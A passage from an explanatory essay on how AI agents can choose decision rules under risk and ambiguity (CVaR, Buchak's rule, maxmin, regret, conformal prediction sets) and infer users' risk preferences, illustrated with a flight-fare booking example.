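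If the traveller foresees this, the best choice by their current preferences is to buy B now. They would pay up to $17.50 to buy before hearing from the client, even though the news is free. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information of this kind. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that anyone who departs from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides the consequences.

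Supporters of Buchak's rule can answer that people may reasonably care about a plan as a whole, and that those who do can stick to it. That seems a fair answer for a single purchase, which leaves no later chance to abandon the plan, but it is less reassuring for an agent that makes dozens of linked decisions.

### Risk measures and their axioms

Engineers and financial regulators more often start from costs. A risk measure, ρ, assigns one number to an uncertain cost Z. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, suggest reading that number as the deposit an imaginary agency would demand before letting a robot operate, so that the owner can cover any costs the robot may incur. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, apply such measures to taxis and investment programs that serve a person. They use convex risk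 measures, which satisfy three axioms.

- *Monotonicity:* if one option costs at least as much as another in every state, its risk is at least as high.
- *Translation invariance:* a sure extra cost of $100 raises the risk by exactly $100.
- *Convexity:* a blend of two positions is no riskier than the same blend of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets is never penalised.

Expected disutility, the average of a curve that steepens as costs rise, is not a convex risk measure, although Capponi and colleagues count it as one. Adding $100 to every cost does not add 100 to the average disutility. *Comparison of various risk measures for an optimal portfolio* (2019) makes the same point about expected utility loss. The certainty equivalent under constant absolute risk aversion satisfies all three axioms of a convex risk measure.

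The most familiar risk measure adds a penalty for variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

mean cost + β × variance

Fare B has a variance of 40,000, so the user switches to A when β exceeds 0.00125. This rule is defensible. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives it from three properties: a guaranteed sum is valued at its face amount, increasing a gamble's spread without changing its mean never makes it more valuable, and the value of independent gambles taken together is the sum of their separate values. The last property lets an agent assess unrelated bookings separately.

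Mean-variance fails monotonicity, however. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one robot controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but with β = 1 it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44. The robot picks the second, which has the lower score, because the variance penalty applies to unusually low costs as well as high ones.

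Value at risk avoids this by using a threshold that costs have at most a stated probability of exceeding. At 20%, Fare B's value at risk is $250. It would still be $250 if a replacement ticket cost $50,000, because the measure does not depend on how bad the worst fifth of cases is. It is also not convex.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over that worst share. For a worst share α it equals

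CVaR(Z) = the minimum over t of: t + (1/α) × E[max(Z − t, 0)]

where t works like a budget and E[max(Z − t, 0)] is the average overspend. CVaR satisfies all three axioms. International banking regulators proposed in the 2010s to replace value at risk with it for market risk, a change that Majumdar and Pavone date to 2014.

Used alone, CVaR can be far too timid. Over the worst 20% of cases Fare B costs $750, and an agent that looked at nothing else would pay $749 for a flexible ticket to avoid it. A weighted sum of mean cost and CVaR is more sensible. If CVaR has weight λ, Fare B scores

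(1 − λ) × $350 + λ × $750 = $350 + $400λ

and the switch to A comes at λ = 1/8. This is also a repaired form of mean-variance. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, work out which penalties for spread can be added to a mean without breaking monotonicity. A fraction of the gap between CVaR and the mean is one of them, and adding it produces exactly this weighted sum.

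The weighted sum is related to Buchak's rule. At λ = 1/8, the agent gives the 20% chance of a move a weight of 30%, which is the same as setting r(0.8) to 0.7 with a straight utility curve. More generally, Majumdar and Pavone recommend the family of measures formed by weighted averages of CVaRs. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) connects that family to the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, which replaces independence with a different axiom. A designer who adopts CVaR therefore also gives up independence, perhaps without noticing.

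CVaR is also sensitive to bad data. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that arbitrarily small contamination of the data can change CVaR by any amount, which is not true of value at risk. If one record in a thousand wrongly showed a $50,000 bill, Fare B's CVaR would jump from $750 to about $996. This sensitivity is the reason for using CVaR when such bills are real, but a typing error would make the agent buy expensive tickets for nothing, so someone should check the extreme records by hand.

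The axioms also do not fit every user. CVaR doubles when all the costs double, but many people who would readily risk $200 would refuse to risk $20,000. Translation invariance is also doubtful for someone short of money, because a certain extra bill of $100 may make them more careful about the next risk. An agency that asks for deposits can ignore these problems more easily than an assistant that serves a person.

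### The same fare, four different users

Each rule can be set so that the two fares tie, but with those settings the rules differ widely on which coin flips the agent should accept. The table shows roughly the smallest prize for which the agent would accept a coin flip that risks a loss of $100 or, in a second case, $1,000. The figures for Buchak's rule assume that utility is linear in money and that r(p) = p^k.

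| Rule | Setting at which the fares tie | Prize needed to risk $100 | Prize needed to risk $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, constant absolute risk aversion | a = 0.0021 | $126 | no prize is enough |
| Buchak's rule | k = 1.6 | $203 | $2,030 |
| Mean-variance | β = 0.00125 | $134, but not more than $1,266 | no prize is enough |
| Mean and CVaR (worst 20%) | λ = 1/8 | $129 | $1,286 |

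The upper limit in the mean-variance row means that an agent with that setting accepts a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $200, but refuses one that loses $100 or wins $1,300. A developer who fits a rule to small purchases and then lets the agent handle savings is relying on the behavior shown in the last column, which the purchases did not test.

### When the agent chooses in stages

The traveller who planned to buy B and then wanted A was using Buchak's rule, but an agent that gives CVaR a weight of 0.15 makes the same switch. While the trip is in doubt, the worst 20% of B's cases are half $750 bills and half $250 ones, so its CVaR is $500. B then scores about $224 against $230 for A, and the agent prefers B because its score is lower. Once the trip is on, the worst 20% are all $750 bills, so B scores $410 against $400 and the agent prefers A. The user's attitude has not changed, but learning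 that the trip is on changes which cases make up the worst 20%.

Gagne and Dayan give an example in which an agent uses only CVaR, over the worst 10% of outcomes. The agent makes a move that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice, between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 otherwise. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to play safe has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. At the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent abandons the plan and plays safe.

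One remedy is to nest the risk measures. The agent computes the risk of the last stage, treats the result as a loss in the stage before, and repeats this back to the present. Its later choices then match its plan, because it made the plan by assuming them. But applying a risk measure at every stage can compound the agent's caution. In a variant of the same example, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that would occur about once in 10,000 tries. The score can also depend on when the agent gets information, not just on the probabilities of the final outcomes, which makes it hard to explain to a user.

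The other remedy keeps the original objective but adds a running total to the state, which is the information on which the agent bases each decision. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the agent needs this total to tell how its next action affects the result as seen from the start. In the CVaR formula, once the budget t is fixed, the agent only has to minimise its average excess over t, which is an ordinary expected-utility problem. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure for rewards, in which a target replaces the budget. The agent subtracts each reward from the target as it comes in, works backwards from the final stage to find the best action for every state and remaining target, and then chooses the best starting target.

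In Gagne and Dayan's example, a suitable target is 1. At the second choice, the safe option falls short of this target by 1, while the gamble falls short by 0.3 on average. An agent that remembers its target therefore gambles, as it had planned.

Keeping a running total can take a lot of computation, so many researchers tried tracking the current risk level instead, a number between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a counterexample in which this popular method picks the wrong actions however finely one divides the scale. The running-total method doesn't have this problem. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that in some problems no single policy that tracks the risk level is best for every starting level, so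 a developer can't always train one agent this way and adjust its risk level later without losing performance. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk profile.

Most measures require a choice between these remedies. Shapiro and Li report that, among the standard measures that depend only on the probabilities, only the mean and the worst case can be split exactly into stages. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* for models whose probabilities are uncertain, where only the average, the worst case and the best case can be split this way.

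But consistency alone is a weak reason to choose a rule, because Shapiro and Li also show that, under mild conditions, one can choose the later risk measures so that a given policy counts as consistent. In practice, one must decide which moment's judgement should govern. Gagne and Dayan simulated a walker crossing a grid towards a goal, with a lava pit along the bottom. The agent using nested CVaR gave up at the start. After slipping close to the pit, the agent committed to its original CVaR objective pressed on, while the one that reassessed its risk at each step turned back. Pressing on serves the plan as the user saw it at the outset, but a user watching the agent near the pit might well want it to turn back.

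### A short guide to choosing

If a loss would be large compared with what the user owns, the natural rule is to maximize expected utility, using a utility curve that flattens as wealth grows. This rule also suits long plans, because it never gives the agent a reason to abandon them. If the curve has constant absolute risk aversion, the agent doesn't need to remember what it has already spent. Before using the curve for larger sums, the designer should work out the largest loss it would lead the agent to accept on a coin flip.

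When a financially comfortable user faces a modest, one-off choice but still wants some protection, a weighted sum of mean cost and CVaR (here, the mean cost in the worst fifth of cases) is easier to justify and explain. If money also has diminishing value for the user, Buchak's rule is better because it represents that separately from the user's wish for protection against bad outcomes.

Sometimes a user wants a guarantee about bad outcomes more than an accurate measure of how they feel about them. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) recommends CVaR for such guarantees and utility-based rules for capturing how people value outcomes. It adds that a designer can combine the two by making CVaR a constraint. For example, a booking agent could minimise expected cost while keeping the average cost of the worst 20% of cases at or below $600.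 Here it would buy Fare A, but it would switch back to non-refundable fares whenever a replacement ticket was cheap enough.

Mean-variance is safe only when outcomes spread fairly evenly around the mean and β is small. Value at risk should not be the only rule when rare losses vary a lot in size. For plans in several stages, a running total suits a budget that the user judges as a whole, such as a year's travel. Nested measures suit plans in which every stage must be tolerable when it arrives, provided someone has checked how much caution the nesting adds.

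## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are not known

Expected utility, CVaR and Buchak's rule all require the probability that the meeting moves. If a new client has written only that the date is "probably fine", the agent may have good reason to put it between 0.1 and 0.4, but no good reason to pick a particular number in that range. Fare B's expected cost is then between $300 and $450, while Fare A still costs $400. To separate ambiguity from risk, suppose that this traveller would go by expected cost alone if the probability were known.

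### Ellsberg's urns

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) retells Ellsberg's best-known example. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A person chooses an urn, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is red. Most people choose the urn with known contents. When the prize is for drawing black instead, most people still choose the known urn.

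No single probability fits both choices. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and preferring it when black wins implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to one. Since the only outcomes are $100 and nothing, neither a different utility curve nor Buchak's risk function can explain these choices.

The choices do make sense if people consider several probabilities and judge each bet by the worst of them. Chen and colleagues suppose that the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 1, so a bet on the unknown urn has a worst-case expected prize of $0, against $50 for the known urn. A much narrower range, from 0.4 to 0.6, has the same effect, because the worst case is then $40 whichever colour wins, still below $50.

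Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that tossing a coin removes the problem. If the person tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on and then draws from the unknown urn, the chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) reports a continuing dispute over whether a mental coin toss achieves this. Once the coin has come up red, the person holds an ordinary bet on red from the unknown urn and may want to back out. Raiffa's method also needs two bets that offset each other. Fare A's cost doesn't fall as a move becomes more likely, so mixing A and B cannot cancel the ambiguity in B.

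An agent should not assume that its user dislikes unknown odds. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid in a different state of the world. The participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 was split. A model with a worst and a best case better fitted the choices of 42.9% of participants, and a model with a single set of probabilities better fitted those of 44.8%. The participants' choices were also about as consistent with expected utility as those of people in a similar experiment with known odds.

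### A single best guess

The simplest rule is to pick one probability and compare expected costs as before. If the agent treats all values from 0.1 to 0.4 as equally likely, the chance of a move averages 0.25, B has an expected cost of $375, and the agent books B. It would also book B if it had seen a thousand meetings and a quarter of them had moved. The rule therefore ignores how much evidence the agent has, which is what people seem to care about in Ellsberg's example.

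An advantage of the rule is that it keeps expected utility's consistency over time. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, cite a proof by Epstein and Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only expected-utility maximisers stay consistent in this way as they learn new information. But this consistency doesn't help the agent find a good guess at the probabilities.

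### Maxmin and milder versions of it

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule in 1989. The agent keeps a set C of probabilities and chooses the action a with the highest value of

minimum over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

where E_P[u(a)] is the expected utility of a if P is correct. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains the axioms behind it. They weaken independence and add ambiguity aversion, which makes a mixture of two equally good options at least as good as either, because the mixture may be a hedge.

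Maxmin picks A because B's expected cost could be as high as $450. But it would also pick A if the probability ranged from 0 to 0.31. B's expected cost would then be $150 lower than A's at 0 and only $5 higher at 0.31, so the agent would give up a possible $150 saving to avoid a possible $5 loss.

One reply is to give less weight to the less plausible probabilities. Under what economists call variational preferences, the agent maximises

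minimum over P of (E_P[u(a)] + c(P))

where c(P) is larger for probabilities that the agent finds less believable. Suppose that 0.2 is the most believable chance of a move and that the penalty for any other chance p is 2,500 × (p − 0.2)² dollars. The value that counts most against B is then 0.3, which gives B a score of $400 − $25 = $375, and the agent books B. The difficulty is to justify the 2,500.

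A simpler compromise gives the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest:

w × worst expected utility + (1 − w) × best expected utility

For the fares, B scores $300 + $150w, so the agent switches to A when w exceeds 2/3. Dembo and colleagues found that the best-fitting weight was usually just above one half. At exactly one half, B scores $375, so a traveller with that attitude should probably get B. However, the rule uses only the two ends of the range, which often have the least evidence behind them, so it gives the same answer whether most of the evidence supports 0.15 or 0.35.

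### Smooth ambiguity

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that uses the whole range. The agent assigns a weight μ to each candidate probability P, like a probability of a probability, and scores an action as

Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(a)])

If φ is a straight line, this is the same as using a single best guess. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes not knowing which P is right, much as a flattening utility curve makes it dislike risk.

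If the agent gives equal weight to the probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, B's expected cost is equally likely to be $300 or $450. If φ also has the constant-aversion shape −e^(−θx), where x is minus the expected cost in dollars, the traveller should switch to A when θ exceeds about 0.0096.

The rule requires weights that an agent with only one vague email to go on can hardly supply. The rule also depends on the scale of utility. Dembo and colleagues point out that the ambiguity coefficient and the scale appear only as a product, so choices alone cannot separate them. Fixing the scale by convention, such as by measuring utility in dollars, avoids this problem for one user but makes comparisons between users somewhat arbitrary.

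### Minimax regret

The agent can also compare each action with what it would have done had it known more. If c(a, p) is the expected cost of action a when the chance of a move is p, the largest regret of a is

maximum over p of [c(a, p) − the lowest expected cost available at p]

If the true chance is 0.1, booking A costs $100 more than necessary. If it is 0.4, booking B costs $50 more than necessary. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the action with the smaller maximum excess cost, which is B.

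Halpern and Leung compare each action with the best one given the actual outcome, instead of the best one given the odds. The regret from buying ticket A is $150 if the meeting stays, and the regret from buying ticket B is $350 if it moves. The largest expected regret is 0.9 × $150 = $135 for A and 0.4 × $350 = $140 for B, so this version narrowly picks A. A developer who says only that an agent "minimises regret" has therefore not specified which ticket it will buy.

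Regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the airline adds Fare C, which costs $460, can be changed for free and pays $300 in cash if the meeting moves. Its expected cost is $430 when the chance of a move is 0.1 and $340 when it is 0.4. Measured against the best expected cost, the largest regrets become $100 for A, $110 for B and $130 for C. Adding C makes the agent switch from B to A, even though it does not buy C. Defenders can reply that regret should depend on what one could have had. That is reasonable when the options are stable, but a booking agent's options depend on its search results, and an airline could add a decoy fare to change the agent's choice.

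| Rule, for a chance between 0.1 and 0.4 | Fare A | Fare B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess of 0.25 | $400 | $375 | B |
| Maxmin | $400 | $450 | A |
| Worst and best case, w = 1/2 | $400 | $375 | B |
| Regret against knowing the odds | $100 | $50 | B |
| Regret against hindsight | $135 | $140 | A |

All five rules pick B if the whole range is below 0.3, and A if the whole range is above it. An agent should therefore check whether its range includes 0.3 before choosing a rule. If it does, the agent should consider whether asking the traveller a question would narrow the range. If the range still includes 0.3, a weight a little above one half is a better default for ordinary purchases than maxmin, which here gives up a possible $100 to avoid a possible $50. Maxmin makes more sense when the bad end of the range would mean ruin.

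### When news arrives in stages

Maxmin can make an agent abandon its own plans. For example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with a probability of exactly 2/3. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with a probability between 1/3 and 1, so a maxmin agent bets on "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. The chance of black is now between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, so the agent wants to switch bets. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the first choice matters only when it isn't, and in that case the agent would rather have made the other bet.

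*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) takes an Ellsberg case in which maxmin is inconsistent in this way and removes the inconsistency by enlarging the set of probabilities. The enlarged set is rectangular, which means that any probability the original set allows for the news can be combined with any probability it allows for the outcomes given that news. In the urn, this makes "red or yellow" the better bet from the start. But it also allows the chance of red to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Halpern and Leung add that rectangularity often fails in practice. As with CVaR, the agent can instead keep to its original plan, which is reasonable if the user agreed to it.

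An agent that works with a range of probabilities also needs a way to learn from evidence. Halpern and Leung describe a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent updates each candidate probability separately and discards none, its range will be just as wide after 100 tosses. They propose giving each candidate a weight and raising the weights of those that predicted the data well. Without this or a similar method, the agent would still put the chance of a move between 0.1 and 0.4 after a thousand meetings with the same client.

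### Getting the range from records

An agent with past records can calculate a range instead of guessing one. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, first shows why the average in the records isn't enough. In large samples, the true expected result is worse than the estimate about half the time. Simeone's remedy is to include every probability within a distance r of the observed frequency, where

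r = √[(m ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here m is the number of possible outcomes, n is the number of records and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability falls outside the range. If the agent plans for the worst case in this range, the chance that the true expected result is worse than planned is at most δ.

If 20 of a client's last 100 meetings moved and δ is 5%, r is about 0.148, so the range runs from about 0.05 to 0.35 and maxmin picks A. With the same share of moves, the agent would need about 220 meetings for maxmin to pick B. But the formula is crude because it has to work for any distribution. A standard exact 95% interval for the same 100 meetings runs from about 0.127 to 0.292, and maxmin then picks B. A developer's choice of statistical method can therefore matter as much as the choice of decision rule.

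### Calibrated forecasts

Most agents get their probabilities from a trained model, not from counting past outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Simeone proves that if an agent maximises expected utility and sees only a calibrated forecast, it can do no better than to treat the forecast as true.

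A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose that half of all meetings have a 5% chance of moving and the other half have a 35% chance. A model that always predicts 20% is calibrated, and an agent that relies on it always buys B, at an average cost of $350. With a model that distinguishes the two kinds of meeting, the agent buys A for the riskier half, lowering its average cost to $337.50.

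Full calibration is also very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with their number. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough. It requires forecasts to be right on average only within each group of cases that lead to the same action. In the fare example, the average forecast over all trips for which the agent books B must match the share of those meetings that move, and the same must hold for A. Acting on the forecast as it stands then gives the best guaranteed expected utility of any policy that relies on the forecast. If even this condition fails, the agent can use a maxmin rule over all the error patterns that the remaining guarantees allow.

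### Prediction sets for cautious agents

Some users care less about the average result than about a result they can count on. For them, a model can supply a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can achieve the best value at risk, defined here as the best result it can guarantee with a chosen probability, using only well-designed prediction sets and a maxmin choice.

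Suppose an agent knows the true odds and considers every set of outcomes with a total probability of at least 90%. Choosing the set and action with the best worst case gives it the action with the best value at risk, which is the best result it can promise with 90% probability. An action does at least as well as its worst result in a set whenever the true outcome is in that set, so the agent can promise that result with 90% probability. Conversely, take the best result the agent can promise from an action at 90%. The outcomes in which the action does at least that well have a total probability of at least 90%, so they form one of the sets considered, and the action's worst result in that set is no worse than the promise.

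Suppose again that the meeting has a known 20% chance of moving. With a 10% risk tolerance, the set of outcomes must have a probability of at least 90%, so it must include both outcomes. The worst case is $400 for A and $750 for B, so the agent must book A. With a 25% tolerance, the set needs only "the meeting stays", which has a probability of 80%. The agent then books B, which costs $250 if the meeting stays. If the chance of a move could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, the agent could not be sure that "the meeting stays" had a probability of at least 75%, so it would have to book A.

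### Risk-Averse Calibration

Real agents don't know the true probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues aim for a guarantee that holds on average over all cases. They prove that an agent can still do as well as possible under this guarantee by using a prediction set and choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome within it. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from any model's probabilities.

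1. For each case and each level of coverage (the probability that the set contains the truth), the algorithm uses the model's probabilities to find the action with the best promise at that level.
2. It sets a single price for coverage across all cases. Cases where extra coverage costs little utility get more of it, and the others get less.
3. It adjusts the price on held-out examples with known answers. For a new case, it tries each possible answer in turn, adds it to the examples as if it were true, and finds the lowest price at which the sets contain enough of the true answers. It keeps the answer if the set at that price includes it.
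4. The agent takes the action with the best worst case over the answers that remain.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model leads to weaker promises. It requires the new case to come from the same source as the examples, so it would not hold if, for example, a strike moved every meeting.

Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on chest X-rays, with four possible diagnoses and four actions. An agent that maximised expected utility on calibrated forecasts did nothing for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration, at a tolerance of 2%, reduced this to below 10% and lost less than 5% of average utility. On film recommendations, at a tolerance of 5%, it recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 and lost 15% of average utility.

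The X-ray result depends heavily on the utility table, which the researchers wrote with AI assistance. The table gives 10 points for leaving a healthy patient alone, 4 for testing one, 8 for testing a patient with COVID-19 and 0 for leaving that patient alone. If those are the only two possible diagnoses, an agent that maximises expected utility does nothing until the chance of COVID-19 reaches about 43%. Few doctors would accept that threshold, but the problem may be the table rather than the decision rule.

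Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, made the worst errors ten times as costly, which lowers that threshold to about 6%. Risk-Averse Calibration then did much worse as the tolerance grew, because it ignores how bad the outcomes outside its set are. Their own method scores an action by

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

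where α is the tolerance, and the second term applies only if the worst loss outside is larger. It stayed stable in the same test, with an average loss close to that of an agent acting on calibrated forecasts. With a 25% tolerance and a set containing only "the meeting stays", Fare B scores $250 + 0.25 × $500 = $375, and the agent books it. If a replacement ticket cost $5,000, B would score $1,500 and the agent would book A, while Risk-Averse Calibration would still allow B.

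A promise that holds on average can also fail often for one particular action. Suppose an agent books A for 90% of trips and promises a cost of at most $400, and books B for the rest and promises at most $250. The promise for A never fails, so the agent meets a 10% tolerance even if every meeting with a B ticket moves and breaks the promise for B. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) modifies the algorithm so that the promise holds separately for each action. On the X-rays, at a tolerance of 5%, the modified algorithm was the only method tested that kept to the tolerance for every action, though it guaranteed somewhat less utility. The theory covers only a finite list of actions, and the guarantees are looser for actions the agent seldom takes.

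All these methods also assume that the developer knows the user's utilities. Kiyani and colleagues leave open how well their method works when the utilities are wrong. The agent can learn from a prediction set that a $750 bill is possible, but not how much the traveller would mind paying it.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

For plans with several steps, engineers often use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with some probability and earns a reward. In the robust version, the agent has a set of possible probabilities, U(s, a), for each action a in each state s. It works backwards from the end of the plan with

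V(s) = maximum over a of minimum over P in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′)V(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is a possible next state and V is the guaranteed value of continuing from a state. This is maxmin at every step. It normally relies on rectangularity, since the worst P in one state has no bearing on the worst P in another.

That assumption can make the agent too cautious. Suppose the traveller has two trips to the same client, and both meetings have the same unknown chance of being moved, between 0.1 and 0.4. Buying B for one trip and C for the other has an expected cost of at most $790, because C's expected cost falls as B's rises. Two A fares cost $800. A robust planner that treats the trips separately assumes a chance of 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, which puts the expected cost of that pair at $880, so it buys two A fares. Linking the steps avoids this mistake but usually makes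 the best plan much harder to compute. Treating them separately is fine when the unknowns are unrelated, such as the weather on one trip and a client's habits on another.

A planner can also be less extreme than maxmin. *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty* (Grau Moya, 2016) presents a planning algorithm that allows for both distrust of the model and limited computing power. An agent that does not fully trust its model may also lack the computing power to search every plan for the one with the best worst case.

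## Finding out how much risk the user wants taken

Every decision rule has a setting for the user's attitude to risk, such as the coefficient a in expected utility, k in Buchak's rule or the weight λ on CVaR. Few travellers could state their own λ, so an agent has to infer it from their answers to test questions, their description of themselves, their written instructions or a record of what they have done.

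### Price lists and lottery choices

Economists often use a price list, a table of paired options in which one option gradually gets better or worse. The person chooses an option in each row, and the row where they switch shows how much they would give up to avoid risk. For the fares, each row could offer a choice between Fare B on its usual terms and a changeable ticket that costs $340 in the first row and $20 more in each later row. A traveller who chooses the changeable ticket up to $420 and Fare B from $440 has a certainty equivalent for B between those two prices.

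That is the number the agent needs, but long lists are tiring, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that the order and range of the rows can affect the answers. Single choices between two lotteries are easier to answer, though each provides less information. Users can also pick one option from an ordered menu. In a German survey, for example, people said how much of a €100,000 lottery win they would invest in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value in two years.

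People's choices about hypothetical money are a poor guide to their choices about real money. In a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, people were more cautious when they would actually receive the payoffs. They also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were real. A user who accepts a possible $750 bill in a setup questionnaire may therefore be less willing to risk it when making an actual purchase.

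The methods also disagree with one another. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students four standard tasks with real payoffs, including two kinds of price list. A student's choices in two tasks implied the same attitude to risk in fewer than half of the pairwise comparisons, and they varied about as much as random choices would. Yet the students' ratings of how risky their choices were matched the choices fairly well. They seem to have understood the risks they were taking, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in how people approach different tasks.

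*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 people. It estimated a reliability of 0.25 for lottery choices and similar tasks, which means that about three quarters of the variation in people's scores is random error. An agent should therefore not treat one such score as an accurate measure of the user's risk preference. Suppose Fare B's certainty equivalent is $390 for the average traveller and $470 according to a new user's answers. On standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate for that user is $410, a quarter of the way from the average to the user's score.

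### Asking people directly

A much simpler method is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Dohmen and colleagues put this question to about 22,000 Germans, and according to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.61 for questions of this kind. Questions about how often people do risky things had an average reliability of 0.60, but the range was wide, from 0.18 for ethical matters to 0.91 for smoking.

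Questionnaires also seem to match people's real risk-taking better than lotteries do. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research on about 1,500 people in which questionnaires were more closely related than lottery-type tasks to how often people took actual risks. Fitting the parameters of cumulative prospect theory did not make the tasks agree better. However, the participants reported their own risk-taking, so part of the questionnaires' advantage may come from comparing one self-report with another. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies have tested any of these measures against records such as hospital visits or share portfolios.

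One kind of measure also can't stand in for another. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. Differences in reliability explained very little of this. In *Farmers' Risk Preferences in Rural China*, farmers' answers to the general question helped predict their choices in a price list, but the two methods put only about 48% of the farmers in the same class (risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking).

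These numbers fall short of the usual standards, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives as a correlation of at least 0.5 between measures of the same thing and about 0.8 when people repeat a test. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports a higher retest reliability, 0.85 over six months, for a general factor extracted from 39 measures, but that is too many measures to give someone who wants to book a flight.

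People have something like a general attitude to risk. In the German survey, answers about driving, health, careers and money had correlations of about 0.5, and a single component accounted for about 60% of the variation. *Beyond money* (Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, 2022) reports that attitudes to non-financial risks also help predict financial decisions. But these links are loose enough that the same person may get to the airport at the last minute and be very careful with a pension.

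### Coarse risk classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should not fit a detailed model to hypothetical lottery choices, because the model would mostly fit noise. They propose starting with the 0–10 question and a few classes. In their example, a travel agent gets people who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, those who answer 4 to 6 three hours before, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent then adjusts to what the user does, but only within one kind of decision, so a user's choices about airports never change how it handles their investments. If the user's behaviour clearly contradicts the class, the agent moves them to another. Their proposal favours the off-the-shelf design over the proxy that copies its user.

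Another reason to accept coarse classes is that the mistakes they lead to often cost little. If a traveller's certainty equivalent for Fare B is $420 and the agent wrongly books B, the traveller is $20 worse off by their own valuation. If the figure is $600, the same mistake costs them $200, but a crude scale is much more likely to detect that much caution.

The proposal still needs testing, and its labels should be used with care, because someone who reaches the airport six hours early may be afraid of missing the flight or may enjoy being there. Asking about the decision at hand, such as how the user feels about paying extra for a ticket they can change, is likely to work better than asking about risk in general.

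### Past choices against written instructions

Many users will tell the agent in words how much risk they want it to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that this works only if people know their attitude to risk and can describe it, and that language models tend to apply instructions too widely. Stating the scope of the instruction may help with the second problem. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) includes prompts that limit a risk-seeking disposition to decisions involving risk or money and specify ordinary tastes in everything else.

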